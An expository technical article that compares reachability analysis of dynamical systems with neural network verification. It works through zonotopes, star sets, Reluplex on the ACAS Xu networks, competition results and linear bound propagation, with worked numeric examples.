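# Reachability analysis and neural network verification: shared methods and different problems

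## The two problems and the sets they compute with

Reachability analysis computes every state that a dynamical system can reach from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to show that a controlled machine stays safe, for example that a car keeps its distance from the car ahead, or that an insulin pump keeps a patient's blood sugar from rising too high. Neural network verification checks that a trained network's output meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set. A typical requirement is that no tiny change to the pixels of a photograph alters the label an image classifier gives it.

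Reachability analysis and neural network verification began in different fields. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, trace the formal study of systems that mix computation with physics to the early 1990s, when computer scientists and control theorists both took it up. Much of the work on networks began later, in computer vision and machine learning, as Everett (2021) recounts in *Neural Network Verification in Control*. The subjects meet when a neural network controls a physical system, and both exist because tests of single points miss rare failures. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulated a small switching system from 5,000 random starting states, and one of its four modes appeared in only six runs. They have also met realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations found no violation, although a more exhaustive search found one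 quite easily.

### Two questions about a set

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, f = fₙ ∘ … ∘ f₁. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's output zᵢ₋₁ by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to each entry, so zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). The most common activation in this literature is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) states the verification problem with an input set X and a set Y of allowed outputs. The problem is to determine whether x ∈ X always implies f(x) ∈ Y, or equivalently whether f(X) ⊆ Y, where f(X) is the set of all outputs that inputs in X produce.

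For an image classifier, X holds every image within some small distance ε of a given photograph, and Y holds every output vector in which the correct label scores higher than each of the others. Everett turns the check that f(X) lies within Y into a series of minimisations, one for each rival label. Each finds the smallest margin over X between the correct label's score and the rival's, and the property holds if every minimum is positive. Computing a box around f(X) requires changing only the objective, to find the smallest and largest value of each output coordinate.

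A reachability problem starts with a plant, the physical system under control. Its state x is a list of numbers such as position, speed and angle. The state changes according to a differential equation ẋ = g(x, u) or, in discrete time, an update xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ, uₜ), where u is the control input. If a neural network f computes the input from the state, then u = f(x), and in discrete time the loop becomes a single function, F(x) = g(x, f(x)). In *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober and How (2024) define the reachable set at step t, written Rₜ here, as the result of applying F t times to the initial set X₀. Chen and Sankaranarayanan ask whether any trajectory from X₀ enters an unsafe set U within a time horizon T. The system is safe when Rₜ ∩ U is empty for every t up to T, which may be infinite.

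Many control tasks also require the system to reach a goal. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore pairs the avoid condition with a reach condition, which requires that from every starting state, the system is in a goal set G at some step. That step may differ between starting states, so one may arrive at step 10 and another at step 14. The paper's procedure tests the stronger condition that the whole computed set lies inside G at a single step. A controller can satisfy the reach condition and still fail this test, even if the sets are computed exactly.

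### A layer as a time step

Both problems push a set through a chain of functions and compare the result with a region, and the parts match one for one.

| Network verification | Reachability analysis |
|---|---|
| input set X | initial set X₀ |
| one layer | one time step |
| depth of the network | horizon |
| values after layer i | states at step i |
| outputs outside Y | unsafe set U |

*NNV* (2020), which presents a toolbox for both problems, computes a network's output set in this way, passing the set that leaves one layer into the next. When time is discrete and the controller is a network, the match is exact. Writing out the loop for k steps gives one deep network in which controller and plant alternate, with the same weights in every copy. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call this unrolling and state closed-loop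 safety as a network verification problem, requiring that the range of the unrolled network over X₀ not intersect U. A single query of that form covers only the state at step k. Verifying safety over the whole horizon requires one query per step, or a network that also passes its intermediate states to the output.

The same technique applies to recurrent networks, which feed their hidden state back into themselves. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier methods that expand such a network over a fixed horizon into a large equivalent feedforward network.

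Cai and colleagues give two reasons why the closed loop is still hard to verify after unrolling. A plant contains operations that network verifiers may support badly or not at all. For example, if the verifier's estimated range for an angle extends past 90 degrees, the tangent has no finite bound. The unrolled network also grows with every step and can become too complex for even the leading verifiers.

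### Where the likeness stops

A network analysed alone, or in open loop, is a function from inputs to outputs with a fixed depth. A plant in a closed loop usually moves continuously, so the analysis has to cover the moments between the controller's readings of the state, which may be a tenth of a second apart. The feedback can also continue indefinitely. Everett points out that the network's outputs influence its next inputs, so any looseness in the bounds on the outputs compounds over time, a problem that isolated networks never face. The specification is also larger. A network verifier usually tests a few inequalities on one output vector, while a controlled system has to stay out of U at every moment, and U may change with time.

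The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared open-loop verifiers every year since 2020. The 2026 edition listed 13 tools and 3,618 problem instances (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong verdict.

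ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition attached to a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for closed loops in which a neural network controls a plant. In its eighth edition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results without ranking the tools.

The networks differ in size by orders of magnitude. VNN-COMP includes VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of its specifications perturb all 150,528 pixel values at once. The controllers at ARCH-COMP have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. Reachability methods can handle much larger systems when the dynamics are linear: Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite analyses with more than a billion state variables, but nonlinear dynamics reduce that number to tens. The competitions' problems also overlap,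 since a few VNN-COMP benchmarks combine a plant and a stability certificate (a function that satisfies local conditions implying a property of all trajectories) in one network.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

Exact sets are seldom practical to compute. If the input set of a ReLU network is a polytope, a set with flat faces, the exact output set is a union of polytopes. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes the final check as several linear programs, one of the easier kinds of optimisation. But the number of polytopes can double with each neuron, and the decision problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. Reachability for dynamical systems is harder still. It is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, even when the velocity is constant within each region of space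 and there are only three state variables.

Tools therefore compute an enclosure, or over-approximation, which is a set that certainly contains the true one. If an enclosure of f(X) lies inside Y, then f(X) does too, and if an enclosure of Rₜ misses U, then Rₜ does too. The converse does not hold, because an enclosure can include points outside the true set. Suppose the true outputs of a network fill the interval from 0 to 1, the specification sets an upper limit of 1.1, and the enclosure runs from −0.2 to 1.3. The property holds, but the tool can only return "unknown" because the enclosure crosses the limit. Chen and Sankaranarayanan show a case of this kind with an automated insulin pump. Using computed sets, they prove that a patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours under one version of the control algorithm, but they cannot establish the bound under another version,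 which may or may not be safe.

A method is *sound* if its answer "verified" is never wrong for the model it analyses. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always answers "verified" or "falsified" and never "unknown". Enclosures make a method sound. To make it complete as well, network verifiers add branch and bound. They split an undecided problem in two, either by cutting the input set or by fixing a ReLU as active or inactive, compute bounds for each part, and repeat until every part has an answer. Closed-loop tools also split sets, but this seldom makes them complete. *NNV* offers exact analysis only for piecewise-linear networks joined to linear plants in discrete time, and only enclosures for plants with nonlinear differential equations.

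An enclosure cannot supply a counterexample either, because it may overlap U at points that no trajectory reaches. Tools find counterexamples by trying individual points. Sasaki and colleagues describe how CORA, a reachability toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If one breaks the specification, CORA recomputes that run with sets, because the simulation is only approximate.

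A proof holds only for the model the tool analyses, which may differ from the deployed network. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while a deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic that rounds at every operation. Ladner and colleagues had to write rules for the borderline cases. If a submitted counterexample violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to penalise another tool that reports a proof. Bugs can also lead a tool to report a false proof, so one VNN-COMP benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains deliberately hidden counterexamples to expose such errors.

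### Boxes and zonotopes

An enclosure needs a shape that a computer can store and transform efficiently. The simplest choice is a box, which has one interval per variable. It contains all x with |x − c| ≤ r, entry by entry, where c is the centre and r is the vector of half-widths. A linear map x ↦ Ax generally turns a box into a tilted shape, so a method that works only with boxes must enclose that shape in a new box. The new box has centre Ac and half-widths |A|r, where |A| is the matrix A with each entry replaced by its absolute value.

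A zonotope can tilt. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₗ, the generators, and it contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₗgₗ, with each αᵢ between −1 and 1.

In the plane, two generators at right angles make a rectangle, and a third in a new direction makes a hexagon. A box is the special case with one generator along each axis. Linear maps and Minkowski sums of zonotopes can be computed exactly and with little computation. Applying a linear map A means multiplying the centre and every generator by A. Computing the Minkowski sum P ⊕ Q, the set of all sums of a point in P and a point in Q, means adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators.

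Those are the operations a linear system needs. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give the basic step as Ωᵢ = e^(Aδ) Ωᵢ₋₁ ⊕ V. The matrix e^(Aδ) carries the previous set Ωᵢ₋₁ forward by a short time δ, and V holds everything disturbances can contribute during that time. If V is a zonotope with m generators, each step adds m generators to the list, so k steps add km. Tools eventually merge some generators to save memory, which makes the set slightly larger.

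A network layer begins with a linear map and a shift, which a zonotope can represent exactly, so only the activation requires an approximation. A star set is more general than a zonotope because it allows any linear constraints on the coefficients α, while a zonotope only bounds each one between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope scales its generators by products of shared factors, so it can represent curved, non-convex sets. A Taylor model, common in tools for nonlinear plants, is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the remaining error.

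### A square that turns

Suppose the initial set X₀ is the square with |x₁| ≤ 1 and |x₂| ≤ 1, and the system rotates the plane by 45 degrees about the square's centre at each step. Every entry of the matrix A is then 1/√2 or −1/√2, about 0.71 in size. Each point returns to its starting position after eight steps, so R₈ = X₀, and no point is ever more than √2 from the centre, which is the distance to a corner of the square.

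If we draw a box after every step, the rule |A|r gives the first box half-widths of 0.71 + 0.71, or √2. This box is the tightest possible, but its corners are 2 from the centre, where no trajectory goes. The next step rotates these unreachable corners too, and the next box has to contain them. Each step multiplies the width by √2, so eight steps multiply it by (√2)⁸ = 16.

Suppose a zonotope starts with the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each step rotates them by 45 degrees. They become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) after one step, (0, 1) and (−1, 0) after two, and return to their starting values after eight. The number of generators and their lengths stay the same throughout.

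| Step | Half-width of the true set | Half-width, re-boxed each step | Half-width of the zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 1 |

If the unsafe region begins at x₁ = 3, the system is always safe, but the boxes cross that boundary at step 4 and the verdict is "unknown" from then on. Over 50 steps, a common horizon in closed-loop benchmarks, the factor exceeds 33 million.

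This growth is the wrapping effect, which Rober and How attribute to repeatedly taking over-approximations of over-approximations. It is distinct from dependency loss, the looseness that arises when a tool treats two quantities computed from the same state as independent. Wrapping also occurs in neural network verification. Interval bound propagation draws a box after every layer, so eight layers that each rotate their input by 45 degrees would loosen its bounds by the same factor of 16. Akinwande and colleagues liken step-by-step boxes to interval bound propagation "on the time axis".

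Drawing fewer boxes also reduces the error, as a better shape does. Eight rotations compose to the identity, so a single box drawn after all eight is exact. Rober and How call sets computed one step at a time concrete, and sets computed across several steps at once symbolic. Composing the steps takes almost no computation for a small matrix. For a loop with a network inside, a symbolic set at step t requires a computational graph with t copies of the loop, so the computation grows with t. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) avoids this growing graph by repeating a one-step bound. *OVERT* (2021) combines concrete and symbolic sets. For example, it computes nine one-step sets, then a symbolic set for step 10 that starts from the set at step 1.

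Rober and How compared these options on a wheeled robot that a small network steers past two round obstacles over 52 steps. Cutting the initial set into 648 cells and computing one-step sets from each proved safety, but it took 540 seconds and all 32 gigabytes of memory. A purely symbolic computation ran out of memory. Alternating between the two kinds of set on a fixed schedule took under ten seconds but did not prove safety. Their own method computes one-step sets until one touches an obstacle, then recomputes that set symbolically, going back at most a chosen number of steps at a time. It proved safety in 9.3 seconds, saving time by accepting loose sets away from the obstacles. They tested only two small systems, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to others.

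The choice of shape also seems to affect performance in practice. Akinwande and colleagues compared their tool, CLIPPER, which reports its sets as boxes, with CORA, which uses zonotopes, on discrete-time versions of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. On a unicycle model of a car, whose direction of motion turns as it drives, CORA took 13.3 seconds and CLIPPER took 79.1. They name rotation of the reachable set as the likely reason, though they did not isolate its effect in an experiment. On a twelve-state airplane model, CLIPPER took 14.6 seconds and CORA produced no usable result. They attribute this to CORA's representation, which needs more computing resources as the number of states and the size of the network grow.

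## ACAS Xu networks checked one at a time

Since 2017, developers of network verifiers have tested their tools on 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network has only five inputs, so exact answers can be found, but the first tool to find them needed hours or days for some properties. Zonotopes and star sets, both already used in reachability analysis, later cut those times sharply.

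### A lookup table in 45 networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft whether to turn, in which direction and how hard. Its original form is a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advisories. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a prototype of these networks to test a new verification algorithm.

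Seven quantities describe an encounter between the aircraft and an intruder:

- the distance ρ between them
- the angle θ at which the intruder appears
- the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own
- the two speeds, v_own and v_int
- the time τ until the two lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The designers picked nine values of τ and trained 45 networks, one for each combination of a τ value and one of the five possible previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, and returns five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

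Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy and tried to prove them. Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching, in which case the network must not advise "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the input set X is

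1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

A relative heading near π means that the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. At these speeds they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. The property holds if the score for "clear of conflict" is never the lowest, so a counterexample is an input in X for which

y_clear ≤ y_k for each of the other four advisories k.

Both conditions are linear, and so is everything in the network except the ReLUs. The property concerns a single output of a single network. A separate case below covers the closed-loop question of whether aircraft that follow a series of advisories miss each other.

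### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The simplex method is a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. It cannot handle a ReLU directly because a ReLU is only piecewise linear. Simplex can solve the problem once every ReLU is fixed as active (input at least zero) or inactive (input at most zero), but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

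Reluplex delays these choices. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first treats them as unrelated. Simplex adjusts the trial values until every equation and bound holds. Reluplex then finds a ReLU whose output is not max(0, input), changes one of the two values to fix it, and runs simplex again to restore any equations or bounds the change broke. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after fixing that ReLU five times.

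Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input x and two hidden ReLUs. The first ReLU receives a = x and returns p, the second receives b = −x and returns q, and the output is y = p + q. Suppose the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

1. All variables start at 0, so y is too small. Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The equation y = p + q now fails, and simplex raises p to 0.5.
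3. The first ReLU has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. Reluplex raises its input a to 0.5.
4. The equation a = x fails, so x becomes 0.5, and then b becomes −0.5.
5. The second ReLU has a negative input and an output of 0, as it should. Every condition holds, and x = 0.5 is the answer.

The search never had to split a ReLU, but on the real networks it does. The bounds it derives make many of these splits unnecessary, because a ReLU whose possible inputs are all positive or all negative has only one case left. Katz and colleagues often saw that splitting about 10 percent of the ReLUs settled the rest. If the bounds on a variable contradict each other, Reluplex can also go straight back to the split that caused the contradiction and undo every later split.

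The first test compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three, two logic solvers answered two each, and two others answered none.

The ten properties took much longer. Reluplex took 28,156 seconds in total, or about 11 minutes per network, to prove property 3 on all 42 networks tested. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it on 41 networks in four and a half days and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. It found property 8, a consistency requirement, to be false for the network tested. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain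 the network.

The size of the input set strongly affected these times. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues asked whether small changes to an input could alter the advisory. For one input, ruling this out took six seconds with changes of up to 0.01 and more than four hours with changes of up to 0.1. A larger set lets more neurons switch between active and inactive.

Reluplex is sound and complete as an algorithm, but the program that Katz and colleagues tested is not strictly sound because it uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. The program restarts from the original equations if the accumulated rounding error grows too large, but they say this does not guarantee correct answers.

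### Why some networks must be hard

Katz and colleagues prove that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no refinement of Reluplex is likely to make it fast on every network. The problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, because running the network on a proposed counterexample shows whether it is valid.

The second part shows that a fast method for networks would also solve 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, and each clause contains three literals, which are true-or-false variables or their negations. The question is whether some assignment makes at least one literal true in every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃:

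c = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

The result is 0 if all three literals are false and 1 otherwise. The negation of x is 1 − x. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the property to check is whether the sum can equal n. It can if and only if the formula has a solution.

This assumes that every input is either 0 or 1, although a network also accepts the values in between. Katz and colleagues add two ReLUs per variable to exclude those values, but the expression they print is 0 at x = 0.5, which satisfies their condition. Requiring max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x) to equal ½ instead is a small change that repairs the proof. This expression is the distance from x to ½, so only x = 0 and x = 1 meet the requirement.

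Ladner and colleagues describe a later VNN-COMP benchmark that uses this construction to encode 100 random formulas as networks with a single hidden layer. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. In 2026, four tools solved all 100. NNV found a solution for each of the 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove that any of the others had none.

### A zonotope meets a ReLU

Reluplex searches for one bad input, while a set-based verifier computes the outputs for the whole set of inputs, as reachability analysis does for states. In 2005 Antoine Girard showed how to compute reachable sets of linear systems with uncertain inputs using zonotopes. Researchers in program analysis separately used zonotopes to bound the variables of numerical programs. Timon Gehr and colleagues at ETH Zurich applied zonotopes to neural networks in 2018 with a verifier called AI2. When a zonotope contained both positive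 and negative inputs to a ReLU, AI2 cut it at zero, processed the two parts and enclosed the results in a new zonotope. Later that year Gagandeep Singh and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single formula in their verifier DeepZ.

Let x be the input of one ReLU and [l, u] its range over the zonotope. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is undecided, and DeepZ replaces y = max(0, x) with

y = λx + μ + μβ, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −λl/2 and β lies between −1 and 1.

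The new factor β adds one generator to the zonotope. For each x, the formula allows every y between the parallel lines y = λx and y = λ(x − l). The ReLU graph lies between these lines and touches the lower one at x = 0 and the upper one at x = l and x = u.

Take l = −1 and u = 2, so that x = 0.5 + 1.5α with α between −1 and 1. The slope λ is 2/3 and μ is 1/3, which gives

y = 2/3 + α + β/3.

The zonotope therefore gives y the range [−2/3, 2]. A plain interval would give the true range, [0, 2], because a ReLU never returns a negative number. The advantage of the zonotope is that y still depends on α, the factor that determines x. Suppose that x also reaches the next layer through another neuron, and that this layer computes y − x, whose true range is [0, 1]. An interval method doesn't track the relation between x and y, so it subtracts [−1, 2] from [0, 2] and gets [−2, 3], which is an example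 of dependency loss inside a network. The zonotope gives [−2/3, 1], which is a third as wide.

### Stars that split and stars that relax

A star set can reduce this error further because it allows any linear constraints on its coefficients α. Researchers had used stars to verify large linear systems before Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues applied them to networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The exact version of the method splits a star in two at each undecided ReLU. In the example, x = 0.5 + 1.5α is zero at α = −1/3. One new star adds the constraint α ≥ −1/3 and sets y = x, and the other adds α ≤ −1/3 and sets y = 0. Together they contain exactly the true outputs. A zonotope cannot be split this way because the parts are generally not zonotopes.

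The worst case for an ACAS Xu network is again 2³⁰⁰ stars, but far fewer appear in practice because most splits leave one side empty or fix whether later neurons are active. Each output star shares its coefficients α with the inputs that produced it. If part of the star is unsafe, the constraints on α for that part therefore describe all the inputs that lead to it, not just a single counterexample.

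The relaxed version keeps one star per layer. For each undecided ReLU it adds a new coefficient for the output y, with three constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ λ(x − l).

In the example, these constraints describe a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2), which has half the area of the zonotope's parallelogram.

| Method | Range of y | Range of y − x |
|---|---|---|
| True values | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
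| Intervals | [0, 2] | [−2, 3] |
| Zonotope | [−2/3, 2] | [−2/3, 1] |
| Relaxed star | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |

The extra accuracy takes more computation. A zonotope's range along any axis is its centre plus or minus the sum of its generators' absolute values along that axis, while finding a star's exact range requires solving linear programs. *NNV* describes a shortcut that first estimates the ranges from bounds on the coefficients, then solves a linear program only where the estimate is too loose to show whether a neuron's input can change sign.

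Tran and colleagues found that their exact method was 19 times as fast as Reluplex on ACAS Xu when it used several processor cores, and more than 70 times as fast as an earlier method based on general polyhedra. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that the relaxed method was about 118 times as fast as Reluplex. The toolbox paper *NNV* repeated the comparison in 2020 on all 45 networks, with four cores for every tool. The exact tools found that properties 3 and 4 each held on 42 networks and failed on three, presumably the three that Katz and colleagues left out of their tests. Property 4 is like property 3, but the intruder is flying away at a lower speed.

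| Method | Property 3: proofs | Property 3: seconds | Property 4: proofs | Property 4: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 42 | 28,454 | 42 | 11,880 |
| Exact star | 42 | 1,371 | 42 | 470 |
| Relaxed star | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
| Zonotope | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| ReluVal | 42 | 416 | 42 | 27 |

The zonotope method was fast but proved almost none of the true properties, while the relaxed star proved about 70 percent of them. Both made a single pass, without splitting. ReluVal, in the last row, uses intervals whose ends are linear formulas in the inputs. These are less precise than stars, but ReluVal cuts the input set into smaller pieces whenever the bounds are inconclusive. It matched the exact star method's verdicts in a fraction of the time, which complicates the case for more precise shapes. With only five inputs, cutting the input set tightens the bounds efficiently.

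The same paper left out properties 1 and 2, partly because they took so long to run. Their input sets are much larger, so an exact method has to follow many more pieces. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) checked all four properties with another exact method, which stores each polytope along with how its faces fit together. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, this method outperformed Reluplex, Reluplex's successor Marabou and the exact star method. Because properties 1 and 2 have the same inputs, a tool that has computed the whole output set for one can check the other without analysing the network again, whereas a solver like Reluplex has to start a new search.

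### Splitting only where the enclosure fails

Stanley Bak, who had worked on reachability tools for linear systems, combined exact and approximate sets in a verifier called nnenum. It follows one star at a time through the network. At an undecided neuron, it first tries a quickly computed enclosure of everything that remains. If that enclosure proves the property for the current star, none of the later neurons needs splitting. If not, nnenum splits the star exactly at that neuron and tries again on each part. It also keeps a zonotope with each star, which gives quick bounds and avoids many linear programs. This is a form of branch and bound in which reachable sets provide the bounds, and it remains complete for ReLU networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that nnenum's developers later added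 a simple form of linear bound propagation, the method behind the strongest current verifiers.

NNV now also tries faster methods before slower ones. In the competition, it first tries random inputs, then a coarse relaxed star, then a tighter one, and finally the exact method if time allows.

ACAS Xu remains a VNN-COMP benchmark. Its 186 instances cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per instance. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. CORA solved 184, nnenum 183 and NNV 177. nnenum also received a penalty on one instance. Vibecheck also comes from Bak's group at Stony Brook University, which had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. It combines zonotopes, stars and linear bounds with a branch-and-bound solver that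 runs on a graphics processor.

PyRAT and CORA both rely on zonotopes, which proved property 3 on only two networks in the 2020 comparison, but these tools also split the problem into smaller parts. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much splitting matters. It propagates linear bounds without splitting and found 54 of the 139 proofs.

Ladner and colleagues number the instances without naming them, but the order and verdicts fit the ten properties in sequence. Assuming the instances follow that order, PyRAT proved property 1 on each of the 45 networks in less than three seconds, including the four on which Reluplex had timed out. For property 3, nnenum's times on the 42 networks where the property holds total about 17 seconds, against nearly eight hours for Reluplex. Part of that gap is due to hardware, since nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors. Reluplex could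 not decide property 7, but six tools found a counterexample to it, the fastest in 0.37 seconds.

The verdict on property 2 seems to have changed for one network. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues tested it on 36 networks and reported that it held on one. In the 2026 results, it holds on two of the same 36. Several tools proved this, and none found a counterexample. Rounding errors in Reluplex may explain the difference.

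Three tools score 100 percent on the original instances, so those instances no longer distinguish the best verifiers. One replacement benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites the networks in existing problems, including some from ACAS Xu, so that each computes the same function with more undecided neurons. This makes the property harder to prove without changing whether it holds. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances of that benchmark, while PyRAT solved 94 and NNV solved 57.

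## Image classifiers with thousands of inputs

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, while an image classifier has one for every colour value of every pixel, or 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. If each value may change by up to ε, the input set is a box in 3,072 dimensions. Splitting the box in half along every dimension would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, compared with 32 for ACAS Xu. A zonotope for this box starts with 3,072 generators and gains another at every undecided ReLU.

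For the output, a verifier only has to check whether the correct class's margin over each rival stays positive. It therefore needs a lower bound on one number per rival, which it can get without building the whole output set. Linear bound propagation does this by working backward from the margin to the pixels.

### From the margin back to the pixels

Huan Zhang and colleagues published a version of this method, CROWN, in 2018. It now forms the core of the verifier α,β-CROWN, whose workings Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out in detail. In a ReLU network, only the undecided ReLUs need an approximation. If a ReLU's input x ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, two lines enclose its output:

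αx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ λ(x − l), where λ = u/(u − l) and α is any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line is the same one that bounds the relaxed star's triangle. The slope α of the lower line is free, and every choice gives a sound bound. The method then has four steps:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. The weights are the correct class's row of the final weight matrix minus the rival's row.
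2. Replace each undecided ReLU with one of its lines. A ReLU with a positive weight gets the lower line. A ReLU with a negative weight gets the upper line, because a larger output there makes the margin smaller.
3. Each ReLU's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute that sum and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the pixels remain.

The result is a linear function with margin ≥ a·x + b for every image x in the input box. If the box has centre c and half-widths r, the minimum of that function is

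a·c + b − (|a₁|r₁ + … + |aₙ|rₙ).

If this number is positive, no image in the box gives the rival a higher score.

For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the two terms of f(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) the ranges [1, 3] and [0, 2]. It then subtracts these ranges as if the terms could vary independently, which gives [−1, 3]. Neither ReLU's input is ever negative, so the backward pass can replace each ReLU with its input. This gives (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1, so both bounds equal the exact value.

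If the second term is ReLU(x) instead, its input ranges over [−1, 1] and it needs the two lines. The lower bound on f uses the upper line, (x + 1)/2:

f(x) ≥ x + 2 − (x + 1)/2 = 1.5 + 0.5x, which is at least 1.

The upper bound on f uses the lower line, αx:

f(x) ≤ x + 2 − αx = 2 + (1 − α)x, which is at most 3 − α.

| Method | Range of ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|
| True values | [1, 2] |
| Intervals | [0, 3] |
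| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [1, 3] |
| Linear bounds, α = ½ | [1, 2.5] |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | [1, 2] |

DeepZ's zonotope gives the same result as the row for α = ½. In this example λ is ½, so the two lines are parallel, as they always are in DeepZ. A zonotope thus fixes the slope, and the fixed slope is not always the best one. A slope of α = 1 is not always best either. For a lower bound on ReLU(x) alone, the best slope is 0, because the line αx has its minimum at −α. α-CROWN, the part of the verifier that sets these slopes, adjusts them all by gradient ascent to raise the bound on the property being checked. With the neurons' ranges held fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program over the triangles, but the search needs no linear-program solver.

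Each ReLU's lines depend on a range [l, u] for its input. To get tight ranges, Li and colleagues treat each input as the output of a shorter network and run the same backward pass on that network. The first layer's ranges depend only on the input box, and each later layer's ranges are computed using those of the layers before it.

Other operations need only their own linear bounds. For example, a transformer, the architecture used in language models and some image classifiers, multiplies computed values together. If x ≥ lₓ and y ≥ l_y, the product (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, so xy ≥ l_y x + lₓ y − lₓ l_y, which is linear in x and y. α,β-CROWN has similar bounds for division, sines, exponentials and many other functions, so it can also handle equations of motion.

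### Directions instead of sets

Reachability analysis uses a method closely related to the backward pass. The support function of a set S gives the largest value of d·x over S for any direction d. For a linear map A, the largest value of d·x over the image AS equals the largest value of (Aᵀd)·x over S, because d·(Ax) = (Aᵀd)·x. A tool can therefore leave S unchanged and transform d instead. To check one limit on a linear system after k steps, it multiplies d by Aᵀ k times and then maximises once over the initial set.

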